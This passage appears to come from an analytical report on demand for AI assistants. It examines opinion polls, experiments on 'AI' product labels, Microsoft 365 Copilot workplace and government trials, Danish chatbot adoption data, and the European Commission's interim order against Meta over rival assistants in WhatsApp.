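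Households without internet access are too few to explain the difference. Some respondents may have counted a Google or Microsoft subscription that includes an assistant, which a bank might not recognise as a payment for AI. Others may have counted a cancelled subscription or one their employer pays for. Michigan Public says the number of paying households is growing fast, but the increase of about 10% in a year would raise the share only from roughly 2.7% to 3%.

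### Control, and a poll of 104 readers

Wanting more control over AI is different from wanting less of it, though the two are easily confused. The Verge Today's *Pew research americans want ai out of their personal lives* reports that 61% of Americans wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives, and that 57% felt they had little or none. The 61% would include someone who wants to keep AI in their life but choose which emails it summarises.

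Control can also mean human oversight. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that fewer than one in ten adults would let AI make the final decision on matters such as hiring, loans or parole without human supervision. That finding has little bearing on whether people want a writing assistant in Word.

In a June 2026 poll accompanying Singh's Android Authority article on AI-free products, readers voted on what was more important to them. Of 104 votes, 64% went to fewer AI features, 26% to better AI controls and 2% to more AI features, while 8% expressed no preference. Readers who wanted both fewer features and better controls had to pick one.

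Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points, and these voters selected themselves by opening an article about avoiding AI and choosing to vote. Suppose that 30% of Android users want fewer AI features, and that they are four times as likely as other users to open the article and vote. Then 63% of the voters would favour fewer features, more than double the true share.

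More votes would shrink the margin of error but wouldn't reduce this bias, so DuckDuckGo's far larger vote had the same weakness. A randomly recruited panel, like the one Epoch AI used, avoids much of the problem because people can't sign themselves up, though they can still decline to join.

### What the word "AI" does to a product

Surveys don't show whether people dislike an AI function or just the word "AI". An experiment can separate the two by showing the same product to two randomly assigned groups and mentioning AI to only one.

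Mesut Cicek and colleagues published the best-known experiments of this kind in 2024. In one, two groups read descriptions of a smart television that differed only in whether they included the term "artificial intelligence". Across six experiments, the term consistently made people less willing to buy, which Cicek attributed to lower emotional trust, according to Washington State University's *Using the term ‘artificial intelligence’ in product descriptions reduces purchase intentions*. The effect was stronger for products that people considered risky. Fortune (2024) reported that the researchers compared "AI-powered" with "high tech", so part of the gap in those comparisons could reflect the appeal of "high tech".

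Asking people directly gives a milder result. Parks Associates asked roughly 4,000 Americans how an advertised AI feature would affect their interest in a product they already liked. Captain reported in *Here's a Tip to Companies* that 24% said they would be less likely to buy it, 18% said they would be more likely, and 58% said it would make no difference.

Later experiments found that the effect can reverse. Pierre, Wang and Zambrano Rodriguez, in *Exploring the influence of ‘artificial intelligence’ mentions in advertising*, ran two experiments with more than 600 participants in total. Mentioning AI in an advertisement lowered purchase intention for an invented brand but raised it for a real one, according to the University of South Carolina's *CIC faculty research analyzes AI references in advertising*. The researchers think familiarity with the brand matters. If so, mentioning AI is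 less risky for Microsoft and Google than for a start-up. But each experiment varied only the mention of AI, not the brand, so any other difference between the two experiments could also explain the reversal.

The type of product also matters. Cheng and Nam (2026), in *Understanding the influence of AI labels on consumer psychology*, labelled the model in a product photograph as either AI-generated or human. People found the AI label eerie and were less inclined to express themselves through the product. This effect was larger for symbolic products, which people buy partly to express something about themselves, and disappeared for functional ones. A spreadsheet assistant is functional, but a tool that rewrites messages to friends may be closer to a symbolic product.

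People can prefer AI for some jobs. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), participants were more willing to buy from a company that used AI rather than a person to check its ethical compliance. In one product category, average purchase intention was 5.14 with AI and 4.64 with a human, a difference of 0.42 standard deviations.

Hiding AI use can do more damage than mentioning it. In *AI-washing* (2025), participants learned both what a company said about its use of AI and what it actually did. They scored companies that falsely denied using AI at 2.12, against 3.39 for companies that truthfully said they used none. That gap is 0.97 standard deviations, more than twice the compliance effect. Participants did not significantly penalize companies that falsely boasted about using AI.

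A fall in sales doesn't necessarily mean that people distrust AI. In *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, Choi, Ghose and colleagues randomly assigned 152,634 shoppers on an Asian car-shopping site to seven versions of a product page, most of which summarised other buyers' reviews. Each group had about 22,000 shoppers. When the summary gave both strengths and weaknesses, an "AI-Generated" label raised requests for a dealer appointment from 1,752 to 2,164 but cut purchases from 70 to 38. The researchers think the label made the summary more credible, including its list of weaknesses. If they are right, sales fell because shoppers trusted AI. When the summary listed only strengths, purchases hardly changed, at 85 without the label and 87 with it.

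Most of the other experiments measured intentions, but in *Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) people spent real money on short computer games. Some games were designed by an AI on its own, and others were made by people working with an AI coding agent. Buyers paid an average of 6.8 cents more for the AI's games when they didn't know which were which and 6.0 cents more when they did, a difference that was not statistically significant. The result shows that people will pay more for work they know is an AI's when they have tried it and like it. However, the stakes were low and both kinds of game involved AI, so the result doesn't show how buyers would treat a product made without it.

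The word "AI" can also raise expectations that the product doesn't meet. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) found that an "AI-assisted" label made people expect to perform better, but changed neither their performance nor how usable they found the system. Such a label could lead more people to try a feature without giving them a reason to return.

### Why people use what they say they dislike

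In Britain, 42% of adults would get rid of generative AI entirely if they could, according to YouGov figures in TechRadar's *It's not just you*. The share was 55% among those aged 18 to 24, although other studies suggest that this group includes some of the most active users.

Some of the people who expect harm from AI also use it. In Pew's February survey, 60% of US adults said they read AI summaries above search results, and 71% expected AI to make their personal information less secure. At least 31% of adults must therefore be in both groups, which is more than half of those who read the summaries. The survey also found that 40% expected AI to harm society, but these percentages alone don't prove an overlap there, because all of that 40% could be people who don't read the summaries.

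People may also have different features in mind when they answer questions about AI. Brookings cites a late-2024 study in which about 99% of Americans used a product with AI features every week, but only 36% realised that these products used AI. Someone who tells a pollster that they dislike AI may be thinking of chatbots and AI-generated images, not their navigation app.

Social pressure could explain part of the British result. A student might use AI for essays because everyone else in the class does, and still prefer that nobody had it. It would then be sensible to use AI every day and also want it abolished.

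Some people may also use AI out of habit or because they lack alternatives. In comments published by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, a speaker named Brennan argued that many consumers use AI because they can't avoid it, for example at the top of Google search results. Parks Associates' *Consumer AI Misses the Mark* found that nearly 60% of people using AI models said they liked and appreciated AI, but that their willingness to recommend it was in the same range as for utilities, which people use every day but don't usually recommend to friends.

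Better data could separate these explanations. Matching people's survey answers to their usage records, with their consent, would show whether the objectors are also the users, provided that both sources identified the feature. To measure social pressure, researchers could ask students how much they would have to be paid to give up AI for a term, first alone and then with their whole class. Students who would want much less if everyone stopped, or would even pay for that to happen, are using AI largely to keep up with their classmates. The trade association asked workers only about giving up AI alone. To test for habit, a company that had removed a feature from some of its regular users could offer it back after a month. If few accepted, most had probably been using it only because it was there.

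## What workplace trials measure

An employer can give an AI assistant to a known group of staff and record what they do with it, whereas a survey records only what people say, such as whether they would miss it. Because the employer knows who had access, it can calculate what share of them used the assistant without relying on figures chosen by the seller. If it also chooses the group at random, any later difference between them and their colleagues is probably due to the assistant. Trials can measure both use and benefit, but the staff who take part usually pay nothing, so their use doesn't show whether they would buy the assistant.

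### A randomised trial in 66 firms

Microsoft ran a trial of this kind with 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) covers 7,137 workers, about half of whom were randomly chosen to get Microsoft 365 Copilot. The firms chose who took part but didn't require anyone to use Copilot for particular tasks. The researchers tracked both groups for up to 24 weeks through the activity records that Outlook, Teams and Word create automatically.

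About 90% of the workers with a licence tried Copilot at least once, but the average worker used it in only 41% of weeks. Weekly use peaked at 55% when people first got access, then settled at around 37% in the last two months. The 37% is better evidence of demand than the peak, when people were trying something new and some firms were running introductory training. It may still be a poor guide to other offices, because the product was new and less capable than later versions, which probably lowered use, while the firms were keen to be early adopters and may have picked enthusiastic staff.

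The clearest change was in email, which took workers an average of 11.7 hours a week before the trial. Getting a licence reduced this by an average of 1.3 hours, counting people who ignored Copilot. The researchers estimate a saving of 3.6 hours, or 31%, for people who used Copilot in at least half the weeks because they were given a licence. This estimate attributes the whole average saving to those people, who made up about 36% of the group (1.3 ÷ 3.6), so it is too high if occasional users also saved time.

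Workers replied to about as many email threads as before, so they seem to have done a similar amount of email work in less time. But the researchers measured email time from the messages people opened, so someone who read a Copilot summary elsewhere instead of opening the thread may have saved less time than the researchers measured.

Workers used Copilot most in Teams, yet they spent no less time in meetings. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion paper by some of the same researchers, found that meeting time fell significantly at as many firms as it rose. One explanation is that people can change how they handle email on their own but need their colleagues' agreement to shorten a meeting. The typical participant had only one close colleague with Copilot. Another possible explanation is that meeting summaries made meetings more useful, so people held just as many.

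Documents with several contributors normally took 12 days to finish, and regular Copilot users finished them about three days sooner. The time to finish documents written by one person did not change significantly, and neither did the total number of documents completed. The researchers could not see the documents' contents, so they could not tell whether quality had improved.

Microsoft's marketing team recruited the firms in the study, Microsoft software supplied the data, and three of the four authors work for the company. However, the paper reports results that a sales department would probably have left out, including the fall in weekly use and the lack of any change in meetings. Random assignment also makes it harder to produce a flattering comparison by choosing who gets the tool.

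Workers in both groups could use other AI tools, and ChatGPT was already public, so the trial measured what Copilot added to the tools people already had. That is the relevant benefit for judging an embedded feature. At the list price of $30 a month, a licence costs about $6.90 a week. An average saving of 1.3 hours a week would cover that if the employer valued an hour of staff time at more than about $5.30 and staff spent the saved time on useful work. An employer could therefore reasonably buy Copilot for everyone even though most staff don't open it in a given week.

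### Trials in government offices

Governments have published several evaluations of Microsoft 365 Copilot. The largest cited here is the UK Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), which covered 20,000 employees in 12 public bodies from October to December 2024. Two of those bodies also published their own evaluations. The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) covers the department's 1,000 licences in more depth. The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) covers a trial that ran until March 2025 and adds a comparison with staff who had no licence. Because these three evaluations overlap, they don't independently confirm one another.

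The Australian Treasury's *Evaluation of a trial of generative artificial intelligence (Copilot)* (2025) describes a 14-week trial in 2024 for which 218 Treasury staff volunteered.

| Trial | Licences | How it estimated time saved | How often people used Copilot | Evidence on productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government Digital Service | 20,000 | Users chose a range of minutes per day | About 80% at least once in 30 days | Users' opinions |
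| Department for Business and Trade | 1,000 | Diaries and a few observed tasks | 64% in an average week, 30% on an average working day | No robust evidence of a gain |
| Department for Work and Pensions | 3,549 | Surveys of users and non-users | 65% said daily | Better self-reported efficiency and quality |
| Australian Treasury | 218 | Did not measure it | 22% said at least four or five times a week | No clear evidence of better work |

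The best-known result, from the UK cross-government trial, is that Copilot saved users an average of 26 minutes a day. The estimate is based on 7,115 survey responses. Respondents chose a range of time saved, and the evaluators averaged the midpoints, counting the top range, "more than an hour", as 60 minutes, which may understate the largest savings. But nearly two thirds of the 20,000 licence holders did not answer, and if none of them saved any time, the average for all licence holders would be about 9 minutes. The true average is probably between 9 and 26 minutes.

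Self-reported use also looks higher than recorded use. In the cross-government survey, 39% of respondents said they used Copilot several times a day. Microsoft's records for the Department for Business and Trade, over almost the same months, show an average of 1.14 actions per licence holder per working day. A minority of heavy users could account for part of the gap, and keen users were probably more likely to answer the survey.

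The Department for Business and Trade gave about 70% of its Copilot licences to volunteers and 30% to people it picked at random. Like most people who find AI in their office software, the second group hadn't asked for it. They accounted for only 18% of the diaries returned, so volunteers were about twice as likely to send one in, though volunteers had also agreed to take part in the evaluation. Among people who replied, the two groups were about equally satisfied. Microsoft's dashboard had no data on individuals, so the department couldn't compare how often each group used Copilot.

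The Department for Work and Pensions had the best comparison of the four, but it didn't assign licences at random. Staff volunteered or colleagues nominated them, and there was no survey before the trial. The evaluators adjusted for differences such as grade, job and enthusiasm for AI, and estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day "across 8 routine tasks". This appears to be an average per task, since the estimates for searching and writing email were 26 and 25 minutes. Adding up all eight would give about two and a half hours a day, which is hard to reconcile with only 30% of users saying they saved more than an hour. The 19 minutes should not be compared directly with the 26 minutes from the cross-government trial.

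Australia's whole-of-government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot has a similar problem. It involved nearly 6,000 licences in 56 agencies, according to The Decoder's *Australian government pilots Microsoft Copilot with mixed results*. *Productivity*, a chapter of the Digital Transformation Agency's evaluation, reports average time savings for seven kinds of task, and these savings add up to 5.4 hours a day. The agency called its estimates a likely upper bound because they assume that staff do each task every day. It also said that the savings were perceived, and that editing and checking reduced them. Puthucode, a Microsoft manager, nevertheless wrote in *Microsoft 365 Copilot delivers productivity gains with Australian public servants* that the evaluation showed "significant productivity gains".

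The Australian Treasury avoided such estimates and calculated a break-even point instead. A mid-level employee would need to move about 13 minutes a week from low-value to high-value work to cover the cost of a licence. This is a small shift, but the evaluation didn't measure whether anyone made it. TechFinitive's *Microsoft 365 Copilot trial isn’t treasured by Australian government* reports that 6% of staff expected beforehand to have little or no use for Copilot, and that 59% said so afterwards. Some had used other AI products that worked better, partly because the Treasury's security settings restricted Copilot. Their disappointment with Copilot at the Treasury therefore doesn't show a lack of demand for AI.

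Participants in the wider Australian trial often forgot that Copilot was in their programs because the interface didn't make it obvious, according to iTnews' *Gov Copilot trial unsettled by usage metrics and unmet expectations*. This supports Microsoft's case for prominent buttons, since low use can mean that people overlooked a feature, even one they had volunteered to test.

### Why minutes saved and work done can disagree

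A worker who reports a time saving has to guess how long the task would have taken without Copilot. The Department for Business and Trade checked such guesses by watching 11 people do set tasks, six with Copilot and five without. An assessor who didn't know who had used Copilot then marked the work. The diary figures in the table are average savings per task, converted to minutes.

| Task | Saving reported in diaries | Observed time with Copilot | Observed time without | Accuracy out of 5, with and without |
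|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports or research | 48 minutes | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 and 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 12 minutes | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 and 4 |
| Making slides | None | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 and 5 |
| Analysing data | 36 minutes | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 and 2.7 |

Copilot was useful for summaries, according to both the diaries and the observations. For data analysis, people reported saving time in the diaries, but in the observations Copilot users took longer and made more mistakes. They finished slides sooner but much less accurately, so timing alone would have been misleading. So few people were observed that differences in skill could explain any of these results, and the department used the observations only to supplement the diaries.

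The department had already reduced the diary figures to allow for work that Copilot created. If someone threw away Copilot's output, or did a task only because they had Copilot, the evaluators counted the time as a loss. This cut the saving for data analysis from 2 hours to 0.6 hours, and turned a 1.5-hour saving for image generation into a half-hour loss. The adjustment is probably too harsh on some new tasks, which may have been worth doing, but it shows how much the result depends on what the evaluators count.

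Saving one person time can also create work for another. A manager may have to correct a report that an employee wrote quickly, and the employee's diary would not include the manager's time. People also don't spend all the time they save on more work. Some of the department's staff used it for strategic tasks, while others went to training sessions or took a walk at lunchtime. A walk may well be a good use of the time and a reason to want Copilot, but it wouldn't be counted as output.

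People may still have saved the time they reported. In the randomised trial, licence holders overall spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email, or about 15 minutes per working day, and regular users spent 3.6 fewer hours, or about 43 minutes per working day. The 26 minutes a day reported in Britain falls between the two. It is plausible as a saving on particular tasks, but it doesn't establish that government departments got more done.

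### How much employers push

In the randomised trial, workers at the least active firm used Copilot in 6.3% of weeks on average, compared with 75% at the most active. The firm a person worked for explained 26% of the variation in individual use, more than twice as much as the person's earlier work habits. Dillon and colleagues suspect that training and management explain the gap between firms, but they had no data on either.

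A Danish study, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), does have such data. It surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, in 11 occupations where chatbots seemed most likely to be useful, including accounting, teaching and software development. The survey covered all chatbots, of which ChatGPT was the most popular, so it measures demand for AI at work more broadly than the Copilot trials do. The table shows the study's estimates for a typical worker, adjusted for occupation, age, gender and experience.

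| What the employer did | Had used a chatbot at work | Used one daily |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% | 7% |
| Provided a company chatbot only | 57% | – |
| Provided training only | 69% | – |
| Encouraged use only | 76% | 18% |
| All three | 93% | 28% |

The first row is good evidence of demand pull, because 41% of workers had tried a chatbot without employer prompting. But daily use was four times as common where employers did all three things. If employers caused the whole difference, their efforts would account for three quarters of daily use in those workplaces. Supplying a chatbot without encouraging its use was associated with the smallest increase, which suggests that providing AI raises use less than telling employees they should use it.

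These comparisons between workplaces are not experimental, so employers may have encouraged chatbots where staff already liked them. The researchers found similar patterns after adjusting for firms' size, age and productivity, and for workers' detailed tasks. The results were also similar when they used colleagues' reports of the employer's policy, which makes it less likely that the patterns arose only because keen users noticed encouragement more.

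Employees who use chatbots with their employer's encouragement may still want to use them. Some may have avoided chatbots for fear of breaking a rule, and encouragement would remove that fear. Others may have felt obliged, particularly at a company such as Shopify, which has publicly made AI use a baseline expectation. If encouragement mainly drew in reluctant people, users' average benefits would probably fall. In an earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), users reported benefits 10% to 40% greater where employers encouraged them. This is evidence against the idea that employers were mostly forcing a useless tool on their staff, though employees may also speak well of a tool because their boss praises it.

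Users reported a modest average saving of 2.8% of work hours, or about an hour in a 37-hour week. Chatbots also created new work, such as checking AI output and, for teachers, detecting homework written by AI. Even among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% said chatbots had added to their workload. A trial that surveys only licence holders would miss this extra workload.

By December 2024, using chatbots had not changed workers' earnings or recorded hours by more than 2% on average, even among daily users. This is weak evidence on whether the time savings were real. The earlier version estimated that only 3% to 7% of productivity gains reached workers' pay. At that rate, a 2.8% gain would raise pay by at most 0.2%, which is too little for the study to detect.

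### How quickly the results age

All these trials tested software from 2023 to early 2025, including the Department for Work and Pensions trial, whose evaluation came out in January 2026. The findings about what Copilot did badly are the most likely to be out of date. They include errors in Excel and slides, and the Australian Treasury's complaint that Copilot couldn't work across several programs at once. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so a few observed Excel exercises from 2024 are a poor guide to current products. The usage rates may also be lower than current use, because Microsoft says daily use of Copilot has grown fast since the trials.

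Agents also make some existing measures less useful. If an agent works on a report for three hours while an employee does something else, time spent in Word no longer shows how much work went into the report. One such request a week could be worth more than 20 requests to reword an email. A trial of agents would have to judge the finished work and count the time people spend giving instructions and correcting mistakes.

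Better models have not solved the problems with asking people how much time they saved. A more capable assistant may even make it harder to guess how long a task would have taken without it, because fewer people will have done that task unaided recently.

### What a trial of demand would need

These trials came closest to measuring demand when researchers asked people about losing Copilot. In the UK cross-government survey, 82% said they would not want to go back to working without it. At the Department for Work and Pensions, 77% were "extremely interested" in keeping their licence, while 50% recalled being that interested in getting one. Using Copilot seems to have increased their interest, as Microsoft would predict. But keeping the licence would have cost these employees nothing, and those who replied were probably keener than those who didn't. The Australian Treasury let participants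 keep their licences unless they said otherwise, so the default would have affected even a count of returned licences.

A better trial would put a price on the choice. After three months with Copilot, each worker could choose between keeping it and receiving a monthly payment, with the size of the payment set by lot and neither option preselected. Suppose the results were as follows:

| Monthly payment for giving up Copilot | Share who keep it |
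|---|---|
| $0 | 85% |
| $5 | 50% |
| $15 | 30% |
| $30 | 12% |

With no payment, Copilot looks slightly more popular than it did in the British survey. At its list price, only 12% of workers keep it. Both figures describe the same people, and the table gives a demand curve, which researchers normally can't observe for an embedded feature. If the employer repeated the trial a year later with a new group and a newer version, and more people kept Copilot at every price, demand would have risen in Mowery and Rosenberg's stricter sense.

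The payments would measure what Copilot is worth to the worker, which may be much less than it is worth to the employer. Many people, for example, would give up their office printer for $30 a month. To measure the value to the business, the employer would also need a randomly chosen group without Copilot, and assessors who mark both groups' work without knowing who used it. The two measures might differ, since staff could value a tool that doesn't improve their work or gladly give up one that does.

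The employer could instead give each worker a budget to spend only on work tools, including Copilot, ChatGPT and Claude at their normal prices. That would show how many people want an assistant built into Word and Outlook when they could buy a separate one for a similar price. The trial should also let workers change their choices after a month or two, since some would miss a tool only after losing it.

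Testing employers' own demand would require varying the price firms pay. Microsoft negotiates its existing discounts, and the firms that get the lowest prices may differ from the rest in other ways, so comparing them wouldn't be a fair test. If Microsoft assigned discounts at random to a few hundred similar customers, it could compare how many seats firms bought at $18 and at $30, and how many they renewed a year later.

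## Whether users can choose a rival: Meta AI in WhatsApp

Unless a rival is just as easy to reach, heavy use of a built-in assistant doesn't show that people prefer it. Suppose that among 100 users of a messaging app, 40 prefer the built-in assistant, 40 slightly prefer a rival, and 20 strongly prefer the rival. If both assistants are one tap away, the rival gets 60 users. If the rival takes half a minute longer to open, the 40 people who slightly prefer it may not bother. If they don't, the built-in assistant gets 80 users, although most people prefer the rival. Use of the less convenient assistant is better evidence of preference, because its users went to extra trouble to reach it.

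Competition lawyers use the terms tying and foreclosure for two ways a company can tilt such a choice. Tying means making people who want one product take a second one with it. It doesn't have to raise the price, as bundling did in Microsoft 365, so it can occur in a free product like WhatsApp. Foreclosure means keeping rivals from customers they need, so that they lose business even when their products are just as good. A company can foreclose rivals by tying, or by refusing to let them onto a platform it controls. European regulators have accused Meta of both.

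### An assistant that users did not request

Meta AI is a general-purpose assistant that Meta has built into chats in WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram. It reached WhatsApp users in much of Europe in March 2025. They could open it from a button on the main screen, the search bar and elsewhere in the app. They could delete a conversation with it, but they couldn't remove the button.

Meta responded to complaints by saying that using the assistant is optional. It is, and a person who types a question to Meta AI has usually chosen to do so. But the alternatives are to use no assistant or to leave WhatsApp and open another app, such as ChatGPT.

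In May 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that Meta AI had a billion monthly users across the company's apps. Some of them may have started a conversation by accident, since the search bar they use to find old messages also leads to the assistant. Meta hasn't published which actions count as use, so nobody outside the company can tell how many people meant to use it. The total also doesn't show how many people used Meta AI in WhatsApp.

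### From the Italian case to the European order

The Italian Competition Authority opened a case in July 2025 over Meta's decision to pre-install Meta AI in WhatsApp. *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures in its Abuse of Dominance*, a post by the competition-law blogger escadas, describes it as a tying case. The authority alleged that WhatsApp was dominant among consumer communication apps, and that Meta was using this position to steer WhatsApp's users towards its assistant "without any prior request" from them. This would let Meta gain users in a new market without having to offer the best product.

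At that time, rivals could still reach people inside WhatsApp through the WhatsApp Business interface, which lets companies such as online travel agents connect their systems to the app and exchange messages with customers. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot had been available this way since late 2024, according to Thurrott's *WhatsApp is Losing its ChatGPT and Copilot Chatbots*. Perplexity and smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke were also available.

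On 15 October 2025 Meta changed the terms of the interface to bar AI companies from offering general-purpose assistants through it. The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that businesses could still use AI for customer support, as long as AI was not the main service they offered. Companies with assistants already on WhatsApp had until 15 January 2026 to remove them.

The Italian authority added the new terms to its case in November and began the process of imposing interim measures, which are temporary orders that apply during an investigation. It imposed them in December, according to the European Commission's *Commission notifies Meta of possible interim measures* (2026). The Commission, which enforces competition law across the EU, had meanwhile opened its own investigation on 4 December.

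Meta's ban on rival assistants took effect on 15 January. The Commission sent Meta formal objections on 9 February, and on 4 March Meta let rivals back in for a fee. In April the European Commission (2026) told Meta that the new policy seemed to exclude rivals just as the ban had, and extended its case to Italy.

On 9 June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days, on the terms that had applied before 15 October. The order lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029, whichever comes first. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover. Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August, according to its law firm, Slaughter and May. The Commission published the full text of its decision on 20 October.

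### The Commission's reasoning and Meta's reply

The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) reports findings made "at first sight", a lower standard of proof than a final decision will require. WhatsApp appeared to have been dominant among consumer communication apps in the European Economic Area (EEA) since at least January 2023. Meta had built the business interface for other companies and had let AI assistants use it, then refused the assistants access. The Commission also found that the fee had the same practical effect as the ban.

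The Commission also had to show urgency. Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, gave its reasons in her *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026). She said the market could tip before the investigation ended, meaning one company could get so far ahead that rivals would no longer have a realistic chance. She thought Meta expected to use WhatsApp's reach to benefit its own assistant and shut out competitors.

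Meta objected that the Commission was letting OpenAI and other very large companies use a paid product for free. ABC News' *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026) quotes it calling the order "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay". The objection has some merit, because Meta designed the interface for businesses to talk to their customers, and a general-purpose assistant could generate far more messages than a travel agent. BGR's *50M People Use ChatGPT On WhatsApp* reported that chatbots had put an extra burden on WhatsApp's systems.

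Meta's own terms gave rival assistants free access until Meta changed its policy. MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* says that the earlier conditions included free "service messages", WhatsApp's term for replies to people who write to a business first. Most of a chatbot's messages are such replies. In its decision, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that technical pressures justified the ban, that rivals didn't need WhatsApp, and that the fees gave them meaningful access.

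A fee could keep rivals out. At a hypothetical five cents per reply, a person who received 200 replies a month would cost a rival $10. Most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing, so OpenAI would lose money on those who used it this way. Meta AI could pay the same fee at no cost to Meta, because the money would stay within the company. A fee that covered WhatsApp's extra costs might still be reasonable.

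Lawyers disagree about how strong the case is. The blogger escadas argues that Meta's terms probably break competition law by themselves, because an earlier EU judgment about Google's Android Auto limits a dominant company's freedom to refuse access to a platform it built for others to use. Steptoe's *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants* argues that the final decision will depend on whether rivals need WhatsApp or merely find it attractive. It also notes that in 2001 a court suspended a similar interim order against the data company IMS Health, and that the Commission later withdrew the order. The Commission has imposed interim measures only once before under its current powers, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019.

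ChatGPT doesn't seem to need WhatsApp to grow. Its weekly users kept rising in 2026, although it was unavailable on WhatsApp for half the year and has returned only in Europe. A small, little-known assistant may depend on WhatsApp much more. GDN Online reported that the complainants included the developer of Poke, the French start-up Agentik and a Spanish rival.

Of the four explanations for a rollout, defence against rivals best fits Meta's conduct, because Meta barred general-purpose assistants but allowed customer-support bots, which don't compete with Meta AI. The burden on WhatsApp's systems could explain part of this different treatment if general-purpose assistants produced most of the extra traffic, but Meta has not published traffic figures for the two groups. Even a company with the more popular assistant would gain some users by removing the alternatives, so the ban doesn't show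 that Meta expected people to prefer the rivals.

### The people who used ChatGPT in WhatsApp

In October 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would have to leave WhatsApp and said that more than 50 million people had used it there. OpenAI's *Continuing your ChatGPT experience beyond WhatsApp* (2025) doesn't give a period for this figure, so it may include everyone who had tried the service since it began in late 2024.

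BGR compared the 50 million WhatsApp users with ChatGPT's total at the time, more than 700 million weekly users. They would be about 7% of that total only if all of them used it every week. If a fifth did, the share would be 1.4%. BGR also said it was unclear whether these people used ChatGPT only in WhatsApp.

Even with these uncertainties, the figure is evidence that many people like having an assistant in a messaging app, which supports Meta's decision to put one there. Meta gave ChatGPT no button on WhatsApp's main screen, so people had to find its phone number and start a chat. They did this even though ChatGPT's own app had more features. Some may have chosen WhatsApp for practical reasons, such as not wanting to create an account or having a mobile plan that includes free WhatsApp data.

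Comparing the 50 million with Meta AI's billion doesn't show which assistant WhatsApp users prefer, because Meta's figure covers several apps and a single month, and Meta AI was much easier to find. The comparison would also need to include Copilot, Perplexity and the smaller assistants, but their makers don't seem to have published comparable figures for WhatsApp.

ChatGPT returned to WhatsApp in the EEA on 13 July 2026, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT returns to WhatsApp in Europe*. People can send it text, pictures and voice messages without an account. They start by messaging a verified contact, 1-800-CHATGPT, as Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT is back on WhatsApp, the EU forced Meta to do it* explains. OpenAI does not appear to have said how many people have messaged it since the return.

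### Close to a natural experiment

Meta's ban and the Commission's order created something like a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes conditions for some people but not for others, as a researcher might do on purpose. WhatsApp users in Europe had rival assistants, lost them and then got some of them back.

| Period | Assistants in WhatsApp in most of the EEA |
|---|---|
| March 2025 to 14 January 2026 | Meta AI, ChatGPT, Copilot and others |
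| 15 January to 3 March 2026 | Meta AI only |
| 4 March to mid-June 2026 | Meta AI, and rivals that paid the fee |
| Since mid-June 2026 | Meta AI, and rivals that chose to return, including ChatGPT from 13 July |

Suppose 1,000 Europeans used ChatGPT in WhatsApp every week before the ban, and afterwards 600 moved to ChatGPT's own app, 250 switched to Meta AI and 150 stopped using an assistant. The 600 cared more about having ChatGPT than about staying in WhatsApp, while the 250 cared more about convenience. If 200 of the 250 went back to ChatGPT in July, those 200 had been using Meta AI mainly because it was the only assistant in WhatsApp. If only 20 went back, most of the 250 had probably found Meta AI good enough or even come to prefer it. Either way, Meta would have counted all 250 as Meta AI users during the ban.

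Researchers could also compare Europe with countries where ChatGPT has not returned to WhatsApp. If Meta AI's use fell in Europe after July but kept growing at its old rate in those countries, the return of rivals would be a likely cause.

Several things make the results harder to interpret. OpenAI had almost three months before the ban to move people to its own app, and urged them to link their accounts so that they wouldn't lose their conversations. Many may have stopped using ChatGPT in WhatsApp well before January and formed new habits by July. Assistants also improved quickly over those six months, so the returning version of ChatGPT was different from the one that had been removed. News reports about its return probably attracted some people who were just curious.

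Comparisons between countries have problems too. The Decoder reports that OpenAI was also launching ChatGPT on Kakao, a South Korean messaging app, and on Viber in other markets, so people outside Europe were getting new ways to reach it. Italy's earlier order may also have made the ban work differently there.

A more basic limitation is that rivals have regained access but not equal prominence. Meta AI is still built into the app, while a person who wants ChatGPT has to know it is available and find the contact. Low use of ChatGPT in WhatsApp could mean that people prefer Meta AI, use ChatGPT elsewhere, or don't know it is back. Heavy use would be easier to interpret, because those people would have chosen ChatGPT even though Meta AI was easier to find.

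Meta knows how many people use Meta AI in WhatsApp each week, and OpenAI knows how many message OpenAI's WhatsApp contact. The Commission can demand both figures for its investigation. Weekly totals by country, from autumn 2025 to the end of 2026, would show more about demand for Meta AI than its count of a billion monthly users does.

A second European order may eventually provide a fairer comparison. On 16 July 2026 the Commission told Google to give rival assistants the same access to Android phone features that its own AI services have. Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point* reports that Google has until 1 August 2027 to make most of the changes. People could then compare Gemini with assistants that can do the same things on the same phone, although Gemini might still be already set up when they buy the phone.

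### Whether people pay for more Meta AI

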